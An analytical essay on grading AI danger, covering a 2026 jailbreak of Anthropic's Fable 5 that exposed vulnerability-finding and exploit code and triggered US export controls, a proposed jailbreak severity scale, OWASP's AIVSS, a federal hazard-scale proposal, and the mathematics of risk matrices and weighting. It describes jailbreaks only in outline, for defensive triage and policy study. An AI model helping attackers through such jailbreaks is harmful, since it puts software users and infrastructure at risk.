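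These thresholds would give an evaluator very little basis for weights. Each subject usually has only one or two thresholds, and a model is either above or below each one. OpenAI's definition of severe harm applies to every subject, so a High in cybersecurity and a High in biology have something in common. But the definition sets only a minimum, so an attack that kills 5,000 people and a pandemic that kills 50 million both count as severe harm.

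The developer that sells the model also sets the threshold, chooses the tests and judges the results. An engineer at John Deere could give a favourite technology too high a readiness level, but couldn't rewrite the scale. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute criticises the frameworks for having "weak teeth" and sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

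Developers are presumably tempted to rate their models as safer than they are, but in the best-known close calls they chose the higher danger rating. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive proof that it had reached the threshold, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. These two decisions don't prove that the system works, particularly since both companies still released their models. A harder test would be a case where the cautious rating would prevent a release.

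*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies' safety policies using 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. This can reveal a badly written policy, but a company with an excellent policy could still misjudge its model.

### The export controls of June 2026

A dispute over one model showed what can happen when a developer and a government have no shared scale. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

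Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They reported that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After the US government learned of the report, the Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

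The government cited national security. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article by a security practitioner, describes the concern as straightforward: if people can get a leading model to produce attack tools, those tools may reach the wrong hands. Anthropic complied but disagreed, calling the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

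In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that when it tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report, many less capable ones also found them, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it names in connection with the exploit demonstration could reproduce that demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards had blocked as a precaution.

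This is good evidence that the specific findings gave an attacker little. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a model that helps with an easy flaw might also help with a hard one that Haiku couldn't find. Anthropic, which had two weeks to check, says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5. Officials who read Amazon's report before 12 June didn't have those test results.

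Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The department had imposed the controls while the old safeguards were in place.

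On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in a letter to Anthropic, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

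Anthropic concluded that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to step in. It began drafting a standard, modeled on CVSS, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Earlier that month, CISA had stopped using CVSS to set deadlines for federal agencies to fix vulnerabilities.

### Which requests count as dangerous

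Anthropic published the draft at the start of July, together with a list of the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5's classifiers should stop. The list is itself an ordinal scale, and it grades tasks:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can tell who has permission to do the work |
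| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic sorts the tasks partly by whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. CVSS, the toxicity classes and the risk groups have no such criterion. It is unnecessary for *Brucella*, but it matters for a program that finds software flaws, which is as useful to a company that wants to fix them as to a thief. An AI evaluator who weighted tasks only by potential damage would give flaw-finding a high weight and miss the benefit to defenders.

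The same request can come from someone a bank has hired to break into its network or from a criminal. A scale for tasks can't distinguish between them, so Anthropic blocks both for now.

### The jailbreak score

Fable 5's safeguards will fail again. According to Resilient Cyber, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Developers will therefore keep facing new jailbreaks and have to decide which to deal with first, as security teams do with software flaws.

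Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes:

| Axis | What the assessor asks | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4, the maximum) | Output that ordinary tools or weaker models can match |
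| Breadth | On how many attack tasks does it work? | Many targets or kinds of attack | A single vulnerability (0) |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It is already public (full score) | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential (0) |

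Capability gain measures uplift and concerns skill at hacking. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only an expert could pick out the three real ones, the score falls because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. Ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one axis and low on the other.

The broadest jailbreaks are called universal jailbreaks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, uses that term when the same added text gets forbidden answers to many different requests, perhaps in unrelated subjects. One worked on early ChatGPT, but Anthropic says nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

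The assessor then follows five steps:

1. Score the capability gain. If it is 0, stop there. The finding is CJS-0, or "Informational".
2. Score the other three axes.
3. Add the four scores.
4. Convert the total into a provisional level: Informational (0), Low (1), Medium (2), High (3) or Critical (4).
5. Raise the level if the rubric seems to understate the real danger. Never lower it.

A zero in CVSS means an attack would do no damage, whereas CJS-0 means an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. If a jailbreak made Fable 5 write ransomware no better than what criminals can already download, it would be rated CJS-0 (Informational), even though Anthropic wants its classifiers to block every request for ransomware.

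Anthropic intends the bands to be exponential, with each level several times as serious as the one below. This improves on scales that leave the distances between levels undefined, but Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" and doesn't give the factor, which makes it hard to calculate with. If each level is three times as serious as the last, one Critical jailbreak equals 27 Low ones. If the factor is five, it equals 125. The simple sum in step 3 also treats a point on one axis as equal to a point on another, which still needs justification.

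The final step allows for cases that a formula handles badly. An assessor might raise the level because a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, the developer can't fix the problem soon, or an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others. CVSS had no equivalent rule when Heartbleed received a score of 5.0.

The ban on lowering a level is a sensible safeguard against a developer who wants its jailbreak to look minor, but it only covers the resulting level. A developer under pressure could still score the axes low, just as a CVSS user chose "physical" to get a flaw under a threshold. Capability gain is the obvious axis to score low, since a 0 there ends the scoring.

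### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, widely used software that records what other programs are doing. The flaw became public in December 2021 and affected a huge number of systems. Anthropic uses Log4Shell in three hypothetical examples in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw.

The first two take place in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell at that time, so the attacker gains a lot and the jailbreak is rated more severe. The third takes place today. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

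The model does the same thing each time, but the alternatives have changed. Taking them into account is reasonable for triage, because a team with one available engineer shouldn't spend the week on a jailbreak that gives attackers what they can get from a free scanner.

The CJS scale scores a jailbreak against what other available tools can already do, which makes it unsuitable for tracking danger over time. Arsenic keeps its toxicity class when cyanide becomes easier to buy, but a jailbreak can become less severe on the CJS scale because a competitor has released a model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. The scores also need not rise when the whole industry becomes more dangerous at once. Suppose five companies each release a model that can find flaws no older tool could find. Attackers now have five sources of help instead of none, but a jailbreak of any one model may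 score 0 because the other four are part of the baseline.

The effect is also convenient for a developer. The June jailbreak, which took Anthropic's best models offline for more than two weeks, would probably score CJS-0 or close to it, since weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. That may well be the right level, but the first step of the scoring rule also follows the same argument Anthropic had been making to the government.

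Discoverability can also change. A jailbreak scores 0 on that axis when a researcher reports it in confidence, and gets full marks once somebody posts it online. Its overall level could therefore rise after publication and fall to 0 when rival models catch up. CVSS separates the answers that can change from a base score meant to stay constant, but no part of a CJS score is constant in that way. Anyone reusing a CJS score, for instance as a weight, would need its date and a list of the tools in the comparison.

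The score also leaves out what the jailbroken model is connected to. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique has very different consequences in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's live systems. CVSS leaves each organisation to account for this context itself, and many never do.

The axes also don't cover whether anyone is using the jailbreak, which is the first question in CISA's older decision tree for software flaws. Anthropic does consider this when deciding how to respond. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is using to devastate power grids or banking systems. For that class, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

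### Who gives the score

Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria much like the first three of Anthropic's axes.

The clearest change is in who proposes the scale. Anthropic's draft came from one company and its partners. *The AI Security Landscape*, congressional testimony by the Forum's director, describes the Forum as an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. With a common scale, a High rating from Google could mean the same as one from OpenAI, and no single company could adjust the rules to suit its latest incident.

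It doesn't settle the main objection, since the members still make the models the scale is meant to rate. Resilient Cyber argues that a framework owned by these companies will have the same credibility problem as a scoring system run by software vendors.

People who report jailbreaks already face disputes over severity. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he and a co-author write that the companies listen but "contest severity", decide by themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would help with these disputes, because the two sides could compare their answers axis by axis, but it wouldn't oblige a company to fix anything.

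The CVSS record is more encouraging than critics suggest, since Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign that software vendors understate the severity of flaws in their own products. But those vendors knew that the database might publish a second score next to theirs, and jailbreaks have no such database. CAISI could perhaps provide the second score, since Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to let it test the new safeguards.

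A second scorer would also show whether people can use the scale consistently. Anthropic's draft includes worked examples but no repeat ratings by independent assessors. Judging whether a jailbreak "significantly accelerates" an expert seems at least as hard as the CVSS question about scope, on which professionals disagreed.

Checking the scores against real attacks will be harder still. EPSS draws on data about the many software flaws that attackers exploit each month. A hospital that is hacked can usually find out which flaw the attacker exploited, but it would seldom know whether the attacker used a jailbroken model, let alone which jailbreak. The model's developer could find some of this in its own logs, but only for its own model.

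Even a count of known jailbreaks would mostly reflect which developers ask for reports. Gleave describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic has since opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security problems. If Anthropic published the findings with their scores, outsiders could at least rate the findings for themselves.

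### OWASP's wider scale

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of the worst security risks in web software, began work on an AI scale before Anthropic did. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) had reached version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it in the summer of 2026. It covers many risks besides jailbreaks, including poisoned training data, manipulated models and misaligned agents, and starts with the main security risks of AI agents.

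Like CVSS, AIVSS has a numerical score, factors for how easy a weakness is to exploit, and an online calculator. The project has added decision trees in the style of SSVC, apparently in response to how CVSS scores were used in practice.

The CJS scale grades a technique for getting past one model's safeguards, and it counts only what an attacker gains. AIVSS grades security weaknesses in AI systems, some of which need no jailbreak. For example, the CJS scale doesn't cover the serious problem of a company's agent deleting the wrong files because someone tampered with the agent's training data.

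Resilient Cyber argues that AIVSS would be the most natural place for a jailbreak scale and warns against every developer and regulator inventing its own scale. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS and discloses this. The project's founders also include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, CISA, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. This group is broader than the Forum's six members but hardly independent of the industry, and Anthropic takes part in both.

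AIVSS also has little outcome data to draw on. OWASP ranked prompt injection, the broad category that includes jailbreaks, first in both its 2023 and 2025 lists of risks for language models. Resilient Cyber describes the ranking as the assessment of hundreds of security professionals. This expert opinion is useful, but it has the same limits as the expert rankings that NIST used to test CVSS.

### A federal hazard scale

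Some campaigners don't want developers to set the scale at all. On 16 September 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and that independent auditors examine the models. The Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI signed the letter, so several of the critics in this debate are allies.

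*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned US policy paper from November 2026, outlines a possible government scale. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

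Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models and check the safeguards during development. They would have full access to the models and facilities, but would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. Separate rules would cover AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Suppliers would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and a company that knowingly hid a serious risk could face civil liability.

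The paper names biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories as models for the levels. Nuclear categories grade a facility's hazard, while biosafety levels grade precautions. A category 1 nuclear facility could do significant harm beyond its site, a category 2 facility could do so across its site, and a category 3 facility only close to the material. The numbers also run in opposite directions, since nuclear category 1 is the most hazardous and biosafety level 4 is the strictest.

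For nuclear categories 2 and 3, the Department of Energy publishes a threshold quantity for each radioactive isotope. If *Q*(*i*) is the amount of isotope *i* at a facility and *T*(*i*) is its threshold, the facility reaches the category when:

Σ *Q*(*i*) ÷ *T*(*i*) ≥ 1

A laboratory with 60% of the threshold for one isotope and 50% of the threshold for another scores 1.1 and is in the category, although neither amount would be enough alone. The formula for mixtures of poisons is nearly the same, and the sum works here because inspectors can measure the amount of plutonium in a building. The policy paper doesn't name a comparable quantity for AI. Without one, the agencies would write verbal descriptions like those of the pathogen risk groups, and would have to decide for themselves how an ability to help with weapons compares with an ability to escape control.

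Using one level for both the hazard and the safeguards would also bring back the design that Anthropic gave up in 2024. The agencies could avoid that by grading the model first, then basing the safeguards on both its grade and its use, since a model inside a sealed government laboratory doesn't need the same protections as one with a billion users.

Federal examiners would address the complaint that developers score their own products, but they wouldn't guarantee that anyone acts on the scores. The Pentagon, which the paper praises for stationing inspectors inside its contractors' factories, keeps starting weapons programmes with immature technologies.

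Six months is a short time to build such a scale, since even the flawed first version of CVSS took about two years. Testing the levels against real incidents is the best idea in the proposal, and the coalition's letter cites a wave of incidents in the summer of 2026 that the agencies could start with. Those incidents would help set the lower levels, but the agencies would have to set the highest levels by judgment, because those would be for catastrophes that haven't happened.

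## Turning ordered levels into weights

Most danger scales have ordered levels, such as Low to Critical for jailbreaks or 1 to 4 for pathogens. A weighted sum requires numbers with meaningful ratios, so to compute one, an evaluator has to turn each level into a weight. The easiest way is to use the level's number as its weight.

### One set of results, two rankings

Suppose an evaluator has put three capabilities on a danger scale and tested two models on each:

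| Capability | Danger level | Model X's success rate | Model Y's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to build a weapon | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Breaking into a company's network | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Writing phishing emails | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the levels themselves are used as weights, X scores 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.7 and Y scores 2.5, so X looks more dangerous. If each level is instead ten times as serious as the one below, the weights for levels 4, 2 and 1 are 10,000, 100 and 10. X then scores 2,059 and Y scores 4,033, so Y looks about twice as dangerous.

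Both sets of weights keep the levels in order, so the order alone doesn't determine which of these two models has the higher total. If *w*(4) is the weight for level 4, and so on, X has the higher total whenever *w*(4) < *w*(2) + 3 × *w*(1). If the weights are picked at random from all those that keep the order and add up to 1, X is ahead exactly half the time.

Using the level numbers as weights makes one success at weapon building (level 4) count as much as four successes at phishing (level 1). Hardly anyone who assigned those levels would agree to that. An evaluator could try to estimate the distances between levels from expert judgment, as Conrow did for readiness levels, but then the weights come from the estimates and the level numbers are only labels.

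### When adding levels works

Many schemes grade likelihood and severity separately and then combine the two grades. Logarithms turn the multiplication in expected harm into addition:

log(likelihood × harm) = log(likelihood) + log(harm)

Adding levels is therefore sound if each point stands for a constant multiple. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives as examples a likelihood class of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year and a severity class of 1 to 10 deaths or the equivalent in injuries. Both span a factor of ten. If all the classes do, a hazard that moves up one class in severity and down one in likelihood keeps the same sum of levels and about the same expected harm. The sum is still rough, since two hazards with identical levels can differ up to a hundredfold in expected harm.

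Adding the two scores also requires a point to represent the same multiple on both scales. If a point of likelihood means five times as likely and a point of severity means ten times as bad, raising severity by one point and lowering likelihood by one doubles the expected harm but leaves the sum unchanged. The evaluator can correct this by counting each likelihood point as about 0.7, the base-10 logarithm of 5. Evaluators can't make that correction for Anthropic's jailbreak scale, because it doesn't define what a point on each axis is worth.

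Multiplying levels is a mistake when each point means a factor of ten. On such a scale, a hazard with likelihood 1 and severity 5 has the same expected harm as one with likelihood 3 and severity 3. Adding the levels gives 6 for both, but multiplying them gives 5 and 9, which wrongly ranks the rare catastrophe lower.

### When a zero should cancel everything

Adding scores gives the wrong result when harm requires several things at once. A model that has the knowledge to explain how to grow a dangerous virus but refuses every request for help doesn't help an attacker. If the evaluator adds points for knowledge, willingness and practical detail, the model still gets points for knowledge. A logarithmic scale can't fix this because zero has no logarithm. The jailbreak scale and CVSS 3.1 each handle one such case with a special rule. The jailbreak scale sets the score to zero when there is no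 capability gain, and CVSS 3.1 does the same when there is no impact.

A better approach is to multiply probabilities along a chain of steps and add expected harm across separate chains. Suppose an attack has three independent steps, and a model gets a user through them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The chance of completing the attack is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, far below the three steps' average of 0.63. If the model can also help with a second, unrelated attack, the total expected harm is the sum of the two, so a model's inability to help with phishing doesn't reduce the risk from its weapons advice.

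*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows how much an overall score can depend on the way its parts are combined. It combines GPT-5's published scores in ten areas of cognition in three ways. The ordinary average was 58%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, was 16%, and the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, rounded to 0%. The main cause of the drop was a zero for storing long-term memories.

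Even the 16% depends on the number Fourati used in place of zero so that the whole product wouldn't be zero. Fourati used one in a million, and one in a trillion would have given about 4%. Fourati prefers stricter averages for general intelligence because a mind that can't form memories is hardly general. That makes sense for generality, but if the same averages were applied to separate dangerous abilities, a low score on one could hide a high score on another.

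### The risk priority number

Engineers have long multiplied levels in failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways a product or process could fail, then rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurring and difficulty of detection. As Wheeler (2011) describes it, the team multiplies the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" and works on the problem with the largest number.

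The 1,000 combinations of ratings yield only 120 different products, and as many as 24 combinations can share the same product. A product of 120, for example, can come from ratings of 2, 6 and 10 in any order, or from 4, 5 and 6. The products are also unevenly spaced, with nothing between 900 and the maximum of 1,000. Raising a rating from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 11%, even though engineers did not judge the first step to be more important.

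Quality Digest (2020) gives an example of two very different failures with the same number:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can kill a customer, but inspectors catch almost all of them | 10 | 8 | 3 | 240 |
| Causes minor annoyance, and inspectors catch few | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The old method partly remedied this by requiring attention for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. Engineers evidently knew that the formula was unreliable for failures that could kill people.

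AIAG (2019), a North American car industry group, announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA, that replaces the risk priority number with tables of "action priority". A team looks up its three ratings and reads off a priority of high, medium or low. The tables give severity the most influence, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard, has since introduced the same method.

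Three priorities produce far more ties than 120 products did. But these ties are deliberate, because the tables group combinations of ratings that were judged to deserve the same response. Under the old system, two failures tied because their ratings happened to multiply to the same number.

### Cox on risk matrices

A risk matrix also replaces arithmetic with a table, usually a grid of frequency against severity with a rating in each cell, like WHO's grid for laboratory work. This doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is "range compression", where hazards of very different sizes get the same rating.

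Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, with a cut-off at 0.5. A hazard is "high" if it is above the cut-off on both, "low" if it is below on both, and "medium" otherwise. Now suppose that worse hazards are rarer, so that frequency = 0.75 − severity. Two hazards on that line might be:

| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Severity × frequency |
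|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

The matrix ranks A above B, though B has the larger expected harm. It makes the same mistake with every pair of one medium and one low hazard on this line, because every medium hazard has an expected harm below 0.125 and every low one has an expected harm of at least 0.125. Choosing at random would rank half of these pairs correctly on average.

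Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's three conditions for a consistent matrix. The top rating should always mean more risk than the bottom one. A small change in likelihood or severity shouldn't move a hazard straight from the bottom rating to the top. At those two extremes, equal risks should get equal ratings. With three ratings, only one 3×3 grid meets all these conditions. It has the top rating in one corner and the bottom rating in every cell for the rarest or the mildest hazards.

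On such a grid, a severe but unlikely outbreak would get the lowest rating, which few biosafety officers would accept. This happens because Cox's axes start at zero, so "unlikely" includes events with almost no chance of happening. Logarithmic bands with a lower limit largely avoid this problem, and they are also the bands for which adding levels works.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the reversal in real data on 12 infections that people could catch from donated blood in Canada. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, which makes reversals more likely. Range compression did occur, since infections rated "low" had expected harms from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. But every infection in the category above had a larger expected harm than any rated "low". The researchers produced a reversal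 only by generating four artificial hazards from a curve fitted to the data.

They concluded that the problem was limited in practice and that people shouldn't abandon matrices. That is a fair reading of a small test, but the test was lenient. They had no measurements of severity, so they gave the five severity levels values of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Their benchmark for the right answer therefore assumed that each level was ten times as serious as the one below.

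The negative correlation is common because people work hardest to prevent the worst events. It probably applies to AI as well, since developers put their strongest safeguards on the most dangerous requests. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods. An evaluator with reliable figures for frequency and damage should certainly do that, but nobody has those figures for AI-assisted catastrophes.

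A priority list can also mislead even when its ranking is correct. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, points out that working down a list may not give the best set of fixes when their benefits are correlated. If the top two safeguards would stop the same attacks, a developer may do better to pay for one of them and another safeguard lower on the list.

### Dawes's case for equal weights

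All this assumes that the weights matter. The best argument that they usually don't comes from the psychologist Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He compared several ways of combining scores to predict an outcome: expert judgment, weights that best fit past cases, and weights chosen without looking at past cases, either all equal or even random with the right sign.

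The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with what happened:

| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient's diagnosis was neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
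| Faculty's later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every row and better than the fitted weights in three of the four. The exception had 861 patients and 11 scores, well above Dawes's rule of thumb that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per score to do better than equal ones.

Dawes thought people were good at choosing which features to look at but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors graded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also gave an overall severity rating. The overall rating didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the feature grades did. Similarly, the questions in CVSS have been useful, but the score calculated from the answers has been less so.

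An AI evaluator has no catastrophes to fit weights to, and Dawes recommended equal weights in such cases. His example was a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Policymakers cared about stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders, but couldn't agree on how much each should count. Two researchers asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets and weighted the three ratings equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the standard one and less risk of injury, and the city adopted it.

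The formula gave its three ratings equal weight, but the ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders turned out to be almost the same, so safety in effect got two thirds of the weight. An evaluator who gives equal weight to five similar phishing tests and one weapon-building test in effect gives phishing an even larger share.

### How strongly AI abilities go together

Dawes's result depends on three conditions. The evaluator must standardise the scores by rescaling them to the same average and spread, and must know whether each score should raise or lower the total. The scores also shouldn't be negatively correlated, because different sets of weights give similar totals only when they aren't. In Dawes's example, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80 when *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated, and this figure rises as the correlation between *X* and *Y* increases.

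AI benchmarks easily meet the last condition. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard to compare 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, which ranged from academic questions to paid office work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

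It is possible to work out what such figures mean for the weights. Let *a*(*i*) and *b*(*i*) be two sets of weights for standardised scores, and let *r* be the correlation between every pair of scores. The correlation between the two totals is:

[(1 − *r*) Σ *a*(*i*)*b*(*i*) + *r* Σ*a*(*i*) Σ*b*(*i*)] ÷ √(*V*(*a*) × *V*(*b*))

where *V*(*a*) = (1 − *r*) Σ *a*(*i*)² + *r* (Σ*a*(*i*))², and *V*(*b*) has the same form. For equal weights against weights of 10,000, 100 and 10, the formula gives:

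| Correlation between abilities | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 0.48 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.58 |
| −0.3 | 0.37 |

At 0.79, even a thousandfold disagreement about weights would leave the overall ranking of models much the same, which strongly supports Dawes.

But part of the 0.79 comes from mixing old models with new ones, which are better at nearly everything. An evaluator usually wants to compare models of about the same age. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the main factor's share of common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate of that drop is very uncertain. Zhu also cites an earlier analysis of another leaderboard, in which adjusting for model size cut the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

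The correlations may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the main factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The later group had only four models, so this is weak evidence at best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a clearer sign of specialisation. It rates models on a single scale but notes that one number can't fully describe them, and it cites an analysis of much the same data in which the second factor was "Claudiness", the tendency of Claude models to be strong at coding but weak at vision and maths.

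### Where rare dangerous abilities break the rule

These are all benchmarks of ordinary abilities. A rare and specific dangerous ability correlates weakly at best with general ability, because most models score zero on it. Suppose only one model in 100 can do a task. Even if that model is the best of the hundred, 2.5 standard deviations above the average in general ability, the correlation between the task and general ability is only about 0.25. If it is a mediocre model that someone has trained for the task, the correlation is about zero or negative.

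Developers can also make a model "unlearn" part of what it knows. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that this technique lowered scores on a test of hazardous knowledge while largely preserving general ability. Two models with the same general score can therefore pose quite different dangers.

Equal weights can hide gains in the ability that matters most. With 20 ordinary tests and one on weapon building, all scored from 0 to 1, a model that goes from 0 to 0.6 on the weapon test raises its average by only as much as a model that gains 0.03 on each of the others. Standardising the scores doesn't fix this. If only one model out of 100 can do the task, it gets the same standardised score whether it succeeds 1% of the time or 90%. If none can, the scores have no spread, so they can't be standardised.

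Dawes's measure of success, correlation, also fits this problem poorly. It is high when a method ranks most cases well, and a single bad miss hardly lowers it. Critics objected at the time that Dawes ignored the consequences of different mistakes. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative, such as picking the best students from a pool of applicants. The decision to release a model is often absolute, because the developer has to decide whether this model needs stronger safeguards, and one miss could account for all of the harm.

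Equal weights still seem right for combining several tests of the same dangerous ability. Scores on five tests of whether a model can troubleshoot virus cultures should have a strong positive correlation, so debating their relative weights probably isn't worthwhile.

### Profiles, trees and ranges of weights

An evaluator can avoid much of the trouble by reporting several numbers. For chemical and biological dangers, Jin and colleagues measure a model's knowledge, its resistance to repeated attempts to get dangerous help, and the usability of its answers when those attempts succeed. They report usability together with how often the model fails to comply, since harmful answers matter little if they almost never appear. Across 12 commercial models, the correlations between knowledge, resistance and usability were only 0.33 to 0.56. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance,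 which a total could easily have hidden.

Profiles can settle some comparisons without weights. If one model is at least as dangerous as another on every measure and more dangerous on at least one, it is more dangerous overall under any positive weights. In Denver, the researchers set aside every bullet that was inferior to some other bullet. Only eight remained, so the best bullet under any weighting would have been one of those eight. Profiles alone can't rank X and Y, because X leads on two capabilities and Y on the third.

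A decision tree can handle such a case if its first question is about the worst danger. An evaluator might call for the strictest safeguards if a model succeeds on at least 30% of level-4 tasks, however it performs on the rest. Y meets that condition and X doesn't. Trees like CISA's and tables like the car industry's are easy to inspect, but they contain value judgments too. Putting level 4 first makes success there matter more than any amount of success at lower levels, and the 30% cut-off means that a model at 29% is treated differently from one at 31%.

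The other option is to keep the weighted sum and show how it changes with the weights. Some AI rankings change little when the scores are combined differently. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how AI agents use financial tools, combines nine measures. When it used the median instead of the average, only one pair of the 13 models swapped places.

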